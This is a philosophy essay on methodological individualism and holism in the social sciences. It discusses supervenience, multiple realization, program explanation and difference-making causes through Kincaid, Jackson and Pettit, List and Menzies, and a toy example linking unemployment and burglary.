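Supervenience gives the individualist only part of a bridge principle, even though it guarantees that facts about individuals settle whether there is a bureaucracy. Our world contains a bureaucracy, so by global supervenience every world with exactly the same facts about individuals, past and present, contains one too. That gives us an "if", but not an "only if", since many worlds with different facts about individuals also contain bureaucracies.

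A reductionist may want to say that a society has a bureaucracy only if certain facts about individuals hold. She can do this by listing every possible inventory of such facts that comes with a bureaucracy, and joining them with "or". Bacon (1986) argued in *Supervenience, necessary coextension, and reducibility* that most forms of supervenience guarantee a necessary match between properties, and that such a match can be a good reason for treating two properties as one. He suspected that many supporters of supervenience had not meant to claim anything so strong.

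The attempt fails when she tries to use this match in a derivation. Line 3 of the reduction has to be a law in a theory of individuals, and psychology has no laws about what happens when everyone who has ever lived has had exactly a given set of thoughts. Nobody could test such a law, because each inventory describes an entire history and at most one of those histories is ever actual. The match also concerns whole worlds, so we can infer from it that there is a bureaucracy somewhere, but not which people make it up. *Supervenience Doesn't Entail Reducibility* (Kincaid 1987) states the conclusion in its title. Leuenberger (2018), in *Global Supervenience without Reducibility*, points out that standard positions about the mind and about morality require that global supervenience doesn't entail reducibility either.

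We can know that a supervenience thesis is true without being able to list any of the lower-level conditions that suffice for a higher-level one. For example, the rules of chess tell us that two games with the same position, the same player to move and the same relevant facts about earlier moves cannot differ in whether White can force a win. Yet for most positions, nobody knows whether White can. Winning positions also share no obvious pattern in which piece stands on which square, so players talk about exposed kings and passed pawns instead.

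Individualists have similarly general grounds for believing in supervenience. They think a bureaucracy can only be made of people and what they do. Epstein would add buildings and filing cabinets to the base, but that would not make the base any easier to list.

### Does irreducible mean inexplicable?

We have to derive a theory's laws to reduce it, but we may not need those laws to explain an event. In *Supervenience and Explanation*, Kincaid argued that lower-level theories explain higher-level events even when we can't reduce the higher-level theory to them, but that their explanations may be incomplete.

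According to Ohta, Kincaid treated explanations as answers to why-questions, and why-questions as asking about a contrast. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may ask why Adam ate it and not Eve, or why he ate an apple and not an orange. Kincaid gave several reasons to think that lower-level theories can answer such questions. A biologist who describes the molecules involved can explain how a liver cell detects and moves large molecules, and explaining how often also explains why. If a higher-level event and a lower-level event are the same event, whatever explains why one happened also explains why the other did.

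Hilary Putnam had argued the opposite with the example of a peg. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side will go through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch across. Putnam thought that the shapes and sizes explain this and that a description of the atoms does not, because countless other arrangements of atoms would have given the same result. Kincaid answered this kind of argument by saying that we are asking about one particular object, whose own molecules determine its shape and hardness. By the same reasoning, a detailed account of who did what in Paris in July 1789 can explain the fall of the Bastille, even if many other crowds could have taken it.

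An individualist account doesn't answer questions about kinds of event, such as what usually causes and follows revolutions. Kincaid discussed the example of the French Revolution in his 1986 paper. Someone who applies laws of individual behaviour to each French citizen has no term for revolutions in general, so she can't connect this one with earlier changes in French classes and religious institutions, or relate it to other kinds of revolution.

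Multiple realization and many-to-many matching are arguments that we can't derive social laws from laws about individuals. They don't show that facts about individuals fail to explain a particular event, and Kincaid didn't claim that they do. Only the argument about the French Revolution is directly about explanation, and it concludes that the individualist's account is partial, not that it is false or empty. That argument also depends on the obstacles to reduction, because an individualist who had her own term for revolutions could ask what causes them. The hidden social information matters for both reduction and explanation, because it blocks the bridge principles and makes some explanations that seem to mention only individuals partly social.

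Ohta objects that every explanation leaves some questions open, so whether one is enough depends on what the listener wanted to know. Someone who asks why a revolution broke out in France and not in England may have no use for a general theory of revolutions. Ohta adds that social explanations are incomplete without individuals. If historians judged that the king's misrule had caused ordinary people no suffering, they would look for another cause, even if misrule fitted their theory well. Both points seem right, but they don't successfully defend explanatory individualism, which requires facts about individuals to be enough for every listener.

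### Can the individualist reinterpret social terms?

Raimo Tuomela thought Kincaid had given up on kinds too early. In *Methodological Individualism and Explanation*, Tuomela (1990) argued that an individualist can reinterpret social talk in her own terms and then use it to explain social phenomena. Some of her terms will correspond directly to the holist's social kinds. Others may not, and Tuomela thought that they arguably need not.

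A bank run is a good case for Tuomela. We can describe it as many people trying to withdraw their money because each expects the others to do so. This description fits runs in different countries and centuries, and helps explain why they spread. However, the money is in accounts, and "account" is a social term. Kincaid (1990), in *Eliminativism and Methodological Individualism*, replied that the reductions on offer either presuppose the social terms they were supposed to eliminate or fail to avoid multiple realization. An individualist who keeps the word "account" has a short description of a run, but it is still partly social. Replacing the word with what people sign, say and expect under each banking system that has ever existed would turn the description into a list again.

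An individualist who has no counterpart for a social kind is in effect proposing to do without it. Sometimes this is reasonable. Few historians now explain wars by the spirit of the age, and nobody misses an individual-level equivalent. But bank supervisors use capital ratios to predict which banks will fail, and anyone who wants to drop them should show that she can predict failures at least as well without them. Kincaid made this demand of Tuomela, saying that eliminating social kinds is highly implausible without a detailed empirical critique of the social sciences, which Tuomela had not provided. So the dispute has to proceed term by term. That fits the view in Kincaid's later book, which Bradie (2016), in *Individualism and Holism in the Social Sciences*, summarises as the claim that the disagreement between individualists and holists is empirical, not conceptual.

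### Which words may the individualist use?

Zahle (2003), in *The individualism-holism debate on intertheoretic reduction and the argument from multiple realization*, argues that whether Kincaid's argument succeeds depends on how narrowly we restrict the individualist's descriptions. She thinks that on a plausible version of individualism, multiple realization doesn't show that social theories are irreducible. Many individualists now use words such as "teacher", "inmate" and "president", because they take these to describe single people. An individualist can then describe a school, whether in ancient Athens or modern Osaka, as some teachers regularly teaching some pupils, so the list of descriptions she needs may shrink to a few items.

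Zahle is right that the length of the list depends on the vocabulary, but a richer vocabulary creates a problem for a strict individualist. She must leave employment out of her supervenience base, and being a teacher is much like being an employee. If she uses sparse descriptions to say what fixes the social facts and rich ones to reduce social theories, she is defending two separate doctrines. A reduction of theories about schools to theories about teachers and pupils could still be worth having, since it would be more detailed, but it would reduce one social theory to another.

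In a later paper, *Why be a methodological individualist?*, Zahle and Kincaid (2019) consider arguments for explanatory individualism from causation, explanatory depth, agency and normativity, and find none convincing. Zahle's two positions are consistent, because a person can reject an argument against reduction without believing that anyone has carried out a reduction.

### Is a long list really an obstacle?

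Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, grants that higher-level properties have many realizations and asks why that should matter. Suppose that S and T are social properties with the lists of realizations P₁, P₂, … and Q₁, Q₂, …. We can then write:

Suppose that if P₁ is present then Q₁ is, if P₂ is present then Q₂ is, and so on. Suppose also that S is present if and only if at least one of the Ps is, and that T is present if and only if at least one of the Qs is. It follows that if S is present, T is too.

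Fodor denied that such a derivation, though valid, explains the higher-level law, because he thought that statements full of "or" can't be laws. Sober answers that "water at a given pressure boils above 100°C" is a law, even though it is shorthand for saying that the water boils at 101°C, at 102°C and so on. He thinks that our not knowing every item on the list is irrelevant to what we could reduce in principle.

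Sober also defends detailed explanations against Putnam. If cigarette smoke contains one of two carcinogens, and one is more dangerous than the other, then a doctor who knows which one a patient inhaled knows something useful that "he smoked" leaves out. The point carries over to banks. Suppose that fragile banks come in two sorts, with depositors who talk to one another every day (P₁) or depositors who are strangers (P₂). Then

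> Pr(run | fragile) = Pr(run | P₁) × Pr(P₁ | fragile) + Pr(run | P₂) × Pr(P₂ | fragile)

If a fifth of fragile banks have talkative depositors, and the chance of a run is 30% at those banks and 2% at the rest, where depositors are strangers, the chance for fragile banks in general is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8, or 7.6%. A supervisor who knows only that a bank is fragile should estimate 7.6%, and one who also knows which kind of depositors it has should estimate 30% or 2%. Sober thinks general and detailed explanations have different virtues and that choosing between them is a matter of taste, but defenders of social explanation would dispute that last claim.

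He adds a result about probability that an individualist should like. If the complete facts about individuals (I) fix the social facts (S), then for any later event E,

> Pr(E | I and S) = Pr(E | I)

Learning about the depositors would usually improve the forecasts of someone who knew only the social facts, but learning that the bank was insolvent wouldn't improve the forecasts of someone who already had the whole inventory of facts about individuals. This asymmetry favours individuals, though nobody will ever have that inventory.

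Sober's reply answers the objection to the word "or" alone, but it helps the physicist more than the individualist. His derivation starts from laws leading from each P to its Q. In physics the same few laws cover every arrangement of particles, so the laws he needs are available in principle. Psychology has no laws from which we could derive what ten thousand depositors will all do next, even given a full description of them, and what they do may depend on events outside psychology, such as a power failure. The reply also does not solve the problem of hidden social information, because a long list is harmless only if we can describe each item without social terms.

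### Is a team the same thing as its players?

Most holists who appeal to multiple realization, including Kincaid, say that each particular team or church is identical with the people in it. They deny only that *being a team* is the same property as any one arrangement of people. Hansson Wahlberg (2017), in *Why the social sciences are irreducible*, agrees that reduction fails but thinks they have missed the reason, which is that a particular team isn't identical with its members either.

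A football team can't be identical with each of its players, or the players would be identical with one another. It seems that it can't be identical with all eleven together either, since it is one thing and they are eleven, although a few philosophers hold that a whole is its parts. It can't be a set of players, because a team remains the same team when it replaces its goalkeeper, whereas a set with a different member is a different set. Hansson Wahlberg also considers and rejects treating teams as objects extended in time as well as space. He concludes that "is a team" is true of something that a theory of individuals never mentions. If so, no individual-level description could apply to exactly the things that are teams, even if there were only one way to make up a team.

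How much this proves depends on what we want from a reduction. Nagel allowed bridge principles to link different things. We could then say that a team exists whenever some players are suitably arranged, and derive laws about teams from laws about players. Hansson Wahlberg accepts weaker bridge principles but says that they fall short of reduction. He wants identities because a correlation alone leaves us with teams as well as players, and doesn't explain why they go together. That is a good reason to insist on identities if we want to show that only individuals exist, but we don't need them just to derive the laws. Supervenience doesn't require identities either, since a team that is distinct from its players could still supervene on facts about individuals.

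If Hansson Wahlberg is right, Kincaid loses one of his reasons for thinking that facts about individuals explain social events, since he can no longer say that the team's victory and what the players did are the same event. But the reason he illustrated with the liver cell doesn't depend on their being the same. We can explain how a team won by describing how its players passed and shot, whether or not the team is something besides the players.

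## When does a social explanation tell us more than an individual one?

If Kincaid is right, economists and sociologists can't replace their theories with theories about individuals. That is a reason to keep social explanations, but a complete account of what everyone did might still be the best explanation of any particular event. Philosophers have proposed two main things that such an account could leave out. We can test both proposals on a small example of the link between unemployment and crime, a link Pettit also uses in arguing against collectivism.

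Suppose a town of ten adults has burglaries in every year when at least three of them are out of work, and in no other year. Each adult either has a job or doesn't, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patterns of employment. Fewer than three people are out of work in 56 of these patterns, and the other 968 all lead to burglaries. This year only Ann, Bob and Cy are out of work, and there are burglaries. Did the burglaries happen because at least three people were out of work, or because Ann, Bob and Cy were?

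### Program explanation

Jackson and Pettit's *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (1992) defended social explanations without attacking individual ones. "Ecumenism" here means accepting explanations at several levels of detail, since we can explain many things with more or less attention to the mechanism that produced them. A detailed explanation of one burglary would follow Bob from the day he lost his job to the night he forced a neighbour's window, while a less detailed one would mention only that unemployment was high.

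On their account, a social condition *programs for* an outcome when it ensures that some individual-level process will produce the outcome, whichever process that turns out to be. Similarly, a computer program that sorts a list of names ensures that electrical events in the machine will put the names in order, though those events could be quite different on another machine.

Pettit has often used the example of a closed flask that cracks when the water inside it boils. One molecule hits the glass hard enough to break a bond. The temperature of the water programs for the crack, because so many molecules in boiling water move fast enough that if that one had been somewhere else, another would almost certainly have done the same.

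Similarly, Bob needed money, noticed a dark house and owned a crowbar, and together these led to a burglary. But with three people out of work, some process like this was going to lead to one. If Bob had been in bed with flu, Cy would have picked a lock on Friday. Someone who follows Bob's movements learns how the burglary came about. From the program explanation, they also learn that there would have been burglaries even without him.

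Jackson and Pettit therefore distinguish causal *efficacy* from causal *relevance*. Bob's need for money was efficacious because it helped produce the burglary. The level of unemployment was causally relevant because it ensured that something efficacious would be present, though it did not itself help produce the burglary.

Pettit later applied a similar idea to causes that are only on standby. He imagined a ball rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts without touching them. The posts don't affect the ball's actual path, but they explain why it would stay roughly on course if something knocked it sideways. Pettit thought self-interest often works like this. People mostly act out of habit or custom, and start calculating only when the habit does them too much harm. Self-interest then explains why the habit is resilient, even if nobody has thought about their interests for years.

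To program for an outcome, a condition only has to be enough for it, and more than one condition can be. The fact that Ann, Bob and Cy were out of work also ensured that there would be burglaries, without determining who would break in where. So we can't choose between our two candidates by the definition of programming alone. An ecumenist may not mind, but anyone who thinks one is the better answer needs a further test.

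### Causes that make a difference

List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, provide such a test, based on the idea that a cause makes a difference to its effect. They borrow Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. The pigeon sees a crimson target and pecks. Since crimson is a shade of red, the target's being crimson was enough to make it peck. But the pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet target too, so it is misleading to give crimson as the cause. Red is a better answer, because the pigeon would not have pecked at a target that wasn't red.

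Their test has two conditions:

> F makes a difference to G if and only if
> (i) if F were present, G would be present; and
> (ii) if F were absent, G would be absent.

Condition (i) rules out causes that are not specific enough, and condition (ii) rules out those that are too specific. Suppose a dose of 150 or 200 milligrams of a drug cures an illness, but a dose of 0, 50 or 100 doesn't. A patient takes 150 milligrams and recovers. "She took more than 50 milligrams" fails condition (i), because 100 would not have cured her. "She took exactly 150 milligrams" fails condition (ii), because 200 would also have cured her. "She took at least 150 milligrams" passes both.

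We can apply the same test to the town. To begin with, let us count all 1,024 patterns of employment as relevant.

| Suggested cause | Patterns in which it holds | Burglaries whenever it holds? | No burglaries whenever it doesn't? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one person was out of work | 1,023 | No, 55 of these patterns have none | Yes |
| Three or more people were out of work | 968 | Yes | Yes |
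| Ann, Bob and Cy were out of work | 128 | Yes | No, 840 of the other 896 patterns have burglaries |

Only "three or more" meets both conditions. If we knew only that Ann, Bob and Cy were not all out of work, we could not infer that the town was safe, because fifteen-sixteenths of the remaining patterns lead to burglaries.

This first version of the test is too crude. When we ask what would have happened if Ann had found a job, we usually consider only situations that are otherwise much like the actual one, not every possible pattern of employment. List and Menzies follow the philosopher David Lewis, who arranged possible worlds in nested spheres around the actual world, with the most similar ones nearest the centre. "If P were true, Q would be true" holds when Q is true in all the nearest worlds where P is true.

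Unlike Lewis, List and Menzies let the innermost sphere include other worlds that differ from ours only in ways that don't matter for the question. Lewis held that no other world is as similar to the actual world as it is to itself, so his innermost sphere contains the actual world alone. Any two facts that both hold would then automatically pass condition (i). For example, there were burglaries this year and at least one person was out of work, so it would follow that if at least one person were out of work, there would be burglaries. If the innermost sphere also includes a world with just one person out of work and no burglaries, "at least one" fails condition (i), as it should.

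### Seven jobs at the mill

Which situations are nearest depends on how people in the town get jobs. Suppose first that the only employer is a mill, which fills its seven jobs by lottery each spring. If Ann had won a job, someone else, perhaps Dee, would have lost one. Three people would still have been out of work, and there would still have been burglaries. "Ann, Bob and Cy were out of work" therefore fails condition (ii). "Three or more were out of work" passes, because it would have been false only if the mill had offered at least one more job, and then there would have been no burglaries.

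Now suppose that there is no mill and no lottery. Ann, Bob and Cy have each turned down a job, which went to someone from outside the town instead. If any one of them had accepted, only two people would have been out of work and there would have been no burglaries. In the nearest worlds where not all three are out of work, exactly one of them has taken a job. "Ann, Bob and Cy were out of work" now meets both conditions, as does "three or more were out of work".

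The two versions have the same 968 patterns that lead to burglaries, so we can't choose between the explanations by counting patterns. List and Menzies would call the link between unemployment and burglary in the mill town *realization-insensitive*, because it does not depend on which people are out of work. In the other town the link is *realization-sensitive*. But if five people there had been out of work instead of three, one of them could have taken a job without preventing the burglaries, and it would matter less who was out of work.

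List and Menzies consider only cases in which the cause determines whether the effect happens. In real towns, unemployment presumably only raises the chance of burglary, so the test would have to be changed to compare probabilities.

### List and Spiekermann's dividing line

List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, use this idea to reconcile the two sides. They distinguish four individualist theses:

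1. Facts about individuals fix all social facts.
2. Every particular social object, such as a given bank, is identical with some individual or combination of individuals.
3. Every social property is identical with some individual-level property or combination of such properties.
4. Every causal explanation of a social phenomenon is at bottom an explanation in terms of individuals.

List and Spiekermann accept the first, ontological individualism, but argue that it doesn't imply the other three. The second doesn't follow because a committee, like Hansson Wahlberg's football team, can outlast its members, even if facts about people determine at every moment whether it exists. The third doesn't follow either, because of multiple realization: having three or more people out of work is not the same property as any one of the 968 patterns.

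The mill town shows that the fourth thesis doesn't follow from the first. Everything that happens there consists of what people do, and the list of who has a job fixes the number out of work. Yet the number, rather than the list, makes the difference to whether there are burglaries.

They argue that we need a social explanation when a social regularity is robust, meaning that it would survive changes in the individuals and actions that make it up. Otherwise, an individualistic explanation may be enough. A person can therefore be an explanatory holist about one phenomenon and an individualist about another. The committee's ruling on the building project fits an individualistic explanation, because one changed vote among the majority would have reversed it.

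One of their political examples comes from social-network theory, the study of how the ties between people affect what they do. Suppose a call to protest spreads through a neighbourhood where almost everyone knows dozens of other residents. If some residents ignore the message, it still reaches their friends through other people. We could rearrange the friendships in many ways and the protest would still happen, so the density of ties explains it better than a list of who told whom. In another neighbourhood, the only link between the northern and southern halves is a shopkeeper with cousins in both. Whether the southern half hears about the protest depends on him, so a good explanation has to include him.

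Researchers can also investigate robustness. Ross (2023) describes a continuing debate about whether social structure or individual choice explains patterns in health, behaviour and the economy. If a district's rate of lung disease has stayed high for fifty years, even though most of its residents have moved away and been replaced, that is some evidence for a structural explanation. It is not conclusive, since similar people may keep moving in. A researcher would want to know whether newcomers with different habits also become ill.

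### Is more detail always better?

Jackson and Pettit quote the social theorist Jon Elster, who thought there were practical reasons for wanting detailed explanations but added that "a more detailed explanation is also an end in itself". They also quote the political scientist Michael Taylor, who wrote that a good explanation should be, among other things, "as fine-grained as possible". On this view, an explanation that names Ann, Bob and Cy is better than one that mentions only how many people were out of work, if the two are otherwise equally good.

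But the two explanations are not otherwise equally good in the mill town. Someone who thinks the burglaries happened because Ann, Bob and Cy were out of work might expect that giving Ann one of the seven jobs would prevent them. That would only put Dee out of work. We have to know that the number mattered to see why the plan would fail, and we can know that without knowing any names.

Elster could answer that we should include both. "Three people were out of work, namely Ann, Bob and Cy" contains everything in the shorter explanation and more. This is a good reply if an explanation is just a collection of information, but someone who reads the longer sentence still has to work out which part made the difference. Sober thought that the choice between general and detailed explanations was a matter of taste. Perhaps it is, if the question is which we would rather read, but it is a question of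 fact whether there would still have been burglaries if Ann had been given a job.

Elster's argument for detail is more convincing when it concerns practical value. We stipulated that burglaries follow no matter which three people are out of work, but somebody studying a real town would have to discover this. Perhaps unemployment and burglary rise together only because the council lays off staff and closes the police station in the same bad years. A researcher who found that none of the burglars had lost a job would have good reason to doubt the social explanation. Detail can also indicate when a regularity will break down. If the burglars are people who can't pay the rent, a generous unemployment benefit might end the burglaries even if unemployment doesn't fall.

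So we often need to know about individuals to find out whether a social explanation is true, but this doesn't make the individual explanation better. A doctor may need a microscope to establish that a town's water is making people ill, but "the water is contaminated" can still be the right explanation of why so many of them are in hospital.

### More than one kind of grain

Mäki (2002), in *Symposium on explanations and social ontology 2*, considered what Jackson and Pettit's ecumenism implies for "economics imperialism", the expansion of economics into subjects that other disciplines study. Mäki objected that the program account conflates different kinds of grain.

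One explanation can be finer than another by being about smaller things, such as people instead of towns. It can also be more specific about things of the same size, or include more of the steps between cause and effect. An explanation can be finer in one of these ways without being finer in the others. For example, "The mill closed its spinning room on 3 March and cancelled forty contracts" is more specific than "Many people expected prices to rise", even though it is about a mill and not individual people.

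This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the town example to defend social explanation, because both candidate causes are about people and their jobs. "Three or more people were out of work" is less specific than "Ann, Bob and Cy were out of work", but it isn't obviously about anything larger. An explanatory individualist can therefore accept every result of the test and conclude only that she should talk about types or numbers of people instead of naming them.

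A larger population doesn't help. In a country with fifty million adults, the number of possible patterns of employment has about fifteen million digits. Yet the phrase "at least one adult in twenty was out of work" picks out a huge class of these patterns in a few words, and it mentions only adults and work. The density of friendships in the protest example is likewise a fact about relations between individuals.

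Whether the unemployment explanation is social depends instead on the word "work", which refers to an institution. A strict individualist must keep that word out of her base, along with "employs". But "Ann was out of work" also contains the word "work", and the reference to an institution has nothing to do with the mill's lottery.

A social explanation is therefore indispensable only if the regularity is robust, so that the names and other particulars don't matter, and the cases have nothing in common that we can describe without social terms. The second condition is plausible for Kincaid's example of bureaucracies. If they tend to resist reform regardless of who staffs them, we probably need the social term to explain why. For the burglaries, the social explanation may be no more than "three or more people were out of work", which many individualists would be happy to use.

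### Do individual causes leave any work for social ones?

There is a more general worry about social causes. If Bob's need for money and his crowbar produced a burglary, it is hard to see what the unemployment rate contributed. Kim raised this worry about minds and brains, using what he called the *exclusion principle*. In List and Menzies's formulation, if a property F is causally sufficient for G, no distinct property that supervenes on F causes G. In the town, the complete pattern of who has a job is causally sufficient for burglaries. The number of people out of work supervenes on that pattern, so the exclusion principle implies that the number does not cause burglaries.

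An individualist should hesitate to use this argument, because it also threatens her own explanations. List and Menzies discuss an experiment by Richard Andersen and his colleagues, who recorded individual neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach. A computer program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many different sequences of firing produce the same average, so many different neural events could realize the same intention. If the exclusion principle is true, the particular sequence caused the monkey to reach, rather than its intention. By the same reasoning, Bob's neurons caused the burglary, rather than his desire for money.

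Kim's argument also assumes that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Physicists have good evidence for this. The corresponding claim about society, that every social event has a sufficient cause among individuals, is much less plausible, as Epstein's example of a power failure at Starbucks suggests.

Jackson and Pettit respond to the worry by granting that the unemployment rate produces nothing but insisting that it is causally relevant. Their program account was supposed to secure a place for the social sciences alongside physics, but Thalos (1998), in *A modest proposal for interpreting structural explanations*, argued that it does not treat that problem in any importantly new way. The objection has some force, since a sceptic who thinks that social conditions produce no effects could accept everything Jackson and Pettit say about efficacy. But the sceptic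 would also have to accept that unemployment ensures burglaries and would have ensured them through other people if Bob had stayed at home, and it isn't clear what more a sociologist needs.

List and Menzies reply more boldly that being sufficient for an effect is not the same as causing it. In the mill town, the exact pattern of employment is sufficient for burglaries but makes no difference to them, since another draw of the lots would have had the same result. They propose a more plausible version of the exclusion principle, on which an effect can't have difference-making causes at both the higher and the lower level. This version fails in the town without the mill, where both the number out of work and the particular people out of work make a difference. It holds in the mill town, but there the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, which List and Menzies call *downwards exclusion*.

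This result is surprising and perhaps too strong. It seems odd to deny that the unemployment of Ann, Bob and Cy caused the burglaries when they were the only people out of work and one of them committed the crimes. Weslake sets out an argument in *Difference-Making, Closure, and Exclusion* that would avoid this result. Our evidence that every caused event has sufficient physical conditions seems also to be evidence that it has physical *causes*. If so, an ordinary cause such as an intention always exists alongside a physical one, and neither excludes the other. The argument draws support from the principle, which Weslake calls independently plausible, that whatever is causally sufficient for an effect is a cause of it. List and Menzies have to reject that principle because, on their account, crimson was sufficient for the pigeon's peck but did not cause it.

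Beebee is fairly confident that some defence of higher-level causes succeeds against the argument from multiple realization, and thinks James Woodward's, which also treats causes as difference-makers, is the most likely to. Whether downwards exclusion survives matters less for social explanation than one might expect. If it fails, the particular pattern of employment and the number out of work both caused the burglaries, which is close to Jackson and Pettit's ecumenism. Even then, a council that wanted to prevent next year's burglaries would do better to ask the mill for an eighth job than to find Ann one of the seven.

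## What separates individualism from collectivism for Pettit?

For Pettit, individualists and collectivists disagree about whether social laws or forces prevent people from being the agents they take themselves to be, who act on what they believe and want. Collectivists think they do. Their view would fit the mill town if unemployment was driving people to steal regardless of what they thought about it, and Bob was wrong to suppose he broke in because he needed money. The fact that there would have been burglaries even if Bob had stayed at home might suggest this. Pettit raises the question in *The Common Mind* (1993) and again in an essay of 2014. Honenberger, in *Rethinking the Individualism-Holism Debate*, a review of the volume containing the later essay, describes Pettit's individualism as the view that social phenomena do not compromise individual agency.

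Pettit calls the question of individualism versus collectivism *vertical*, because it concerns the relation between a society and the individuals in it, not their relations to one another. His individualism is modest in that it doesn't require sociologists to explain anything in terms of individuals or claim that people are especially rational. Pettit's encyclopedia entry *Individualism versus Collectivism* (2015) allows that human agency has limitations and failures. A man who gambles away his wages may be foolish or weak-willed, but he still bets because he wants to win.

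Pettit's example of a collectivist is Durkheim, who observed in *Suicide* (1897) that a country's suicide rate stays much the same for years, although different people die each year. Durkheim attributed the rate to collective tendencies that act on individuals from outside. If he was right, people's private troubles may help explain which of them die, but not how many.

### Overriding and outflanking

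Suppose it is a social law, not a coincidence, that a town has exactly twelve burglaries every year. By late December there have been only eleven. Fay, who is well off and thinks stealing is wrong, is walking home when she finds herself climbing through a stranger's window. The social law *overrides* the laws of psychology, because it requires behaviour that makes no sense given what she believes and wants.

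A social law could also *outflank* the laws of psychology, which means it is consistent with them but can't be derived from them. In this version of the town, nobody acts out of character. Each of the twelve burglars is short of money and notices an unlocked door. But the town always has as many burglars as the social law requires. If Bob had decided against burglary, Dee would have felt tempted instead, and nothing about Dee, Bob or the local economy explains why. According to *Kolektywizm w poziomie* (Paprzycka 2013, the Polish version of a 1998 article), the overriding thesis makes social forces more powerful than psychological ones, while the outflanking thesis makes social regularities a deeper order within which psychological regularities operate.

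Outflanking is easy to confuse with program explanation, in which a social condition ensures that some process or other will produce an outcome. In the mill town, someone else would have stolen if Bob hadn't, because with only seven jobs at the mill, people's ordinary motives are enough to produce another burglar. If a law outflanked psychology, there would still be another burglar, even though people's motives and circumstances didn't ensure it.

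Pettit's example of group selection shows how hard this line is to draw. In group selection, some groups survive and others die out because of how their members behave. Suppose floods regularly ruin the crops in a valley. Villages where people share their grain get through the winter, while villages of misers starve. After a few centuries, it is a law that every village in the valley shares its grain after a flood. Each villager shares out of kindness or habit and has never heard of the law. The law doesn't follow from human nature, since people can be misers, but holds because no misers are left. In *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science* (2000), Pettit describes one form of anti-individualism in much these terms, as the view that social laws have a priority that assures us that the people around at any time will be disposed to satisfy them.

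An individualist can explain the villages, even though they seem to be a case of outflanking. Misers don't share, villages that don't share run out of food after a flood, and people without food die. Given the same people and the same floods, the law about sharing was bound to emerge. The law would outflank psychology only if the villages of misers disappeared even though neither the misers' behaviour nor the weather was enough to destroy them.

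### Laws and facts

We can use supervenience to state what overriding and outflanking have in common. Pettit's individualist accepts the following claim, and a collectivist of either kind holds that it fails for some social laws:

> If two possible worlds have the same psychological laws, operating in the same circumstances, then they have the same social laws.

If the psychology of need and temptation, the seven jobs and the unlocked doors stay the same in the mill town, so does the link between unemployment and burglary. In Fay's town, the law could be different even if everyone's psychology and circumstances stayed the same. It could require nine burglaries a year, or no particular number.

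Supervenience is a better test of outflanking than derivation. If outflanking required only that we can't derive a social law from psychology, Kincaid would be a collectivist, because he thinks multiple realization and hidden social information block such derivations. But he accepts that individuals fix the social facts, and nothing in his argument suggests that bureaucracies make clerks act against their reasons. A collectivist has to say that the social law could have been different while the psychology and the circumstances stayed the same.

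The claim about laws also differs from the claim that social *facts* supervene on facts about individuals, which a collectivist can accept. In Fay's town, what people do, together with whatever makes a house somebody else's, fixes the number of burglaries. Two worlds that match in these respects have the same number of burglaries, even if a social force made Fay break in. Similarly, the positions of puppets fix the pattern they make on the stage, whoever is pulling the strings.

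An individualist in Pettit's sense can also reject the claim that facts about individuals fix the social facts. In Epstein's example, a power failure spoils Starbucks's milk and makes the company insolvent while everyone is asleep, so its solvency doesn't depend only on facts about individuals. But the spoiled milk doesn't prevent anyone from acting on their beliefs and desires. Epstein could therefore be entirely right to reject ontological individualism without supporting collectivism in Pettit's sense.

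Pettit hasn't always distinguished the two claims. In 2000 he described anti-individualism partly as a claim about facts, namely that individuals and their relations could stay the same while social life ceased. A collectivist doesn't need to claim that much. Durkheim could think that collective tendencies drive people to suicide without thinking that a society could vanish while all its members behaved as before. Pettit's 2014 essay describes the dispute better, as one about laws.

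The two claims do connect if we count the holding of a law as a social fact. Imagine two towns where exactly the same people commit the same twelve burglaries every year, in one because of a law and in the other by coincidence. Each individual does the same things in both towns, but the laws differ, so the facts about individuals don't fix all the social facts. Philosophers who follow David Hume in thinking that laws are only regular patterns in what happens would deny that two such towns could exist.

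The strength of the claim about laws also depends on what we include in the circumstances. The claim is trivially true if they include the social laws themselves, and false if they include only what is in people's heads, since psychology alone wouldn't tell us that the mill has seven jobs. A sensible individualist will include the past, other people and material things such as refrigerators. She can do this more comfortably than the ontological individualist can, because she isn't trying to show that society consists only of individuals. She only needs to exclude any social force that competes with people's reasons.

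Daniel Little doubts that psychology has such a central place. Pettit defines physicalism partly by saying that the world obeys the forces or regularities that microphysics is best equipped to describe. *The micro and the social* (2025) rejects the corresponding claim about society. The Ford Motor Company could not exist without people to fill its roles, but that doesn't make psychology the best science for describing the regularities of social life. Different social structures may also produce people with different mentalities. This seems right, but it does not support collectivism, because people whose wants have been changed by a social structure still act on those wants. A tax office can turn a dreamy student into a meticulous clerk, who then checks every form twice because she dreads making a mistake.

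### Pettit's case against collectivism

One of Pettit's three arguments for individualism appeals to parsimony. We already know of many things that lead people to act, including hunger, ambition, habit and fear of what the neighbours will say. A collectivist adds a force of a different kind, which doesn't work through any of these. Pettit compares the independence this gives society to that of the *vis vitalis*, the life force people believed in before they understood the chemistry of living things.

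The comparison is apt. It was reasonable to give up the life force because chemists could explain what it was supposed to explain. But if people's motives and circumstances could not explain something about crime or suicide, parsimony would not be a good reason to reject a social force. So the argument from parsimony depends on another of Pettit's arguments, that no data require a special social force.

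Pettit's examples are regularities that sociologists look for, such as the rise in crime that follows a rise in unemployment. When a factory closes, more people are short of money and have free time, and some of them steal. In 2000, Pettit treated inflation and the decline of religion in a similar way. Prices rise because people, for various reasons, charge more for their goods, and a society becomes more secular as people individually put less energy and faith into religious practice. Pettit thought that it takes empirical research to discover such laws, but that once we have found them, we can usually see how ordinary motives could produce them.

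A sceptic might object that we can make up a story about motives to fit almost anything. If crime had *fallen* when the factory closed, we could have said that people were now at home to watch their houses. So being able to tell such a story isn't much evidence that it is true. A better test is to look for what we would expect to see if collectivism were correct.

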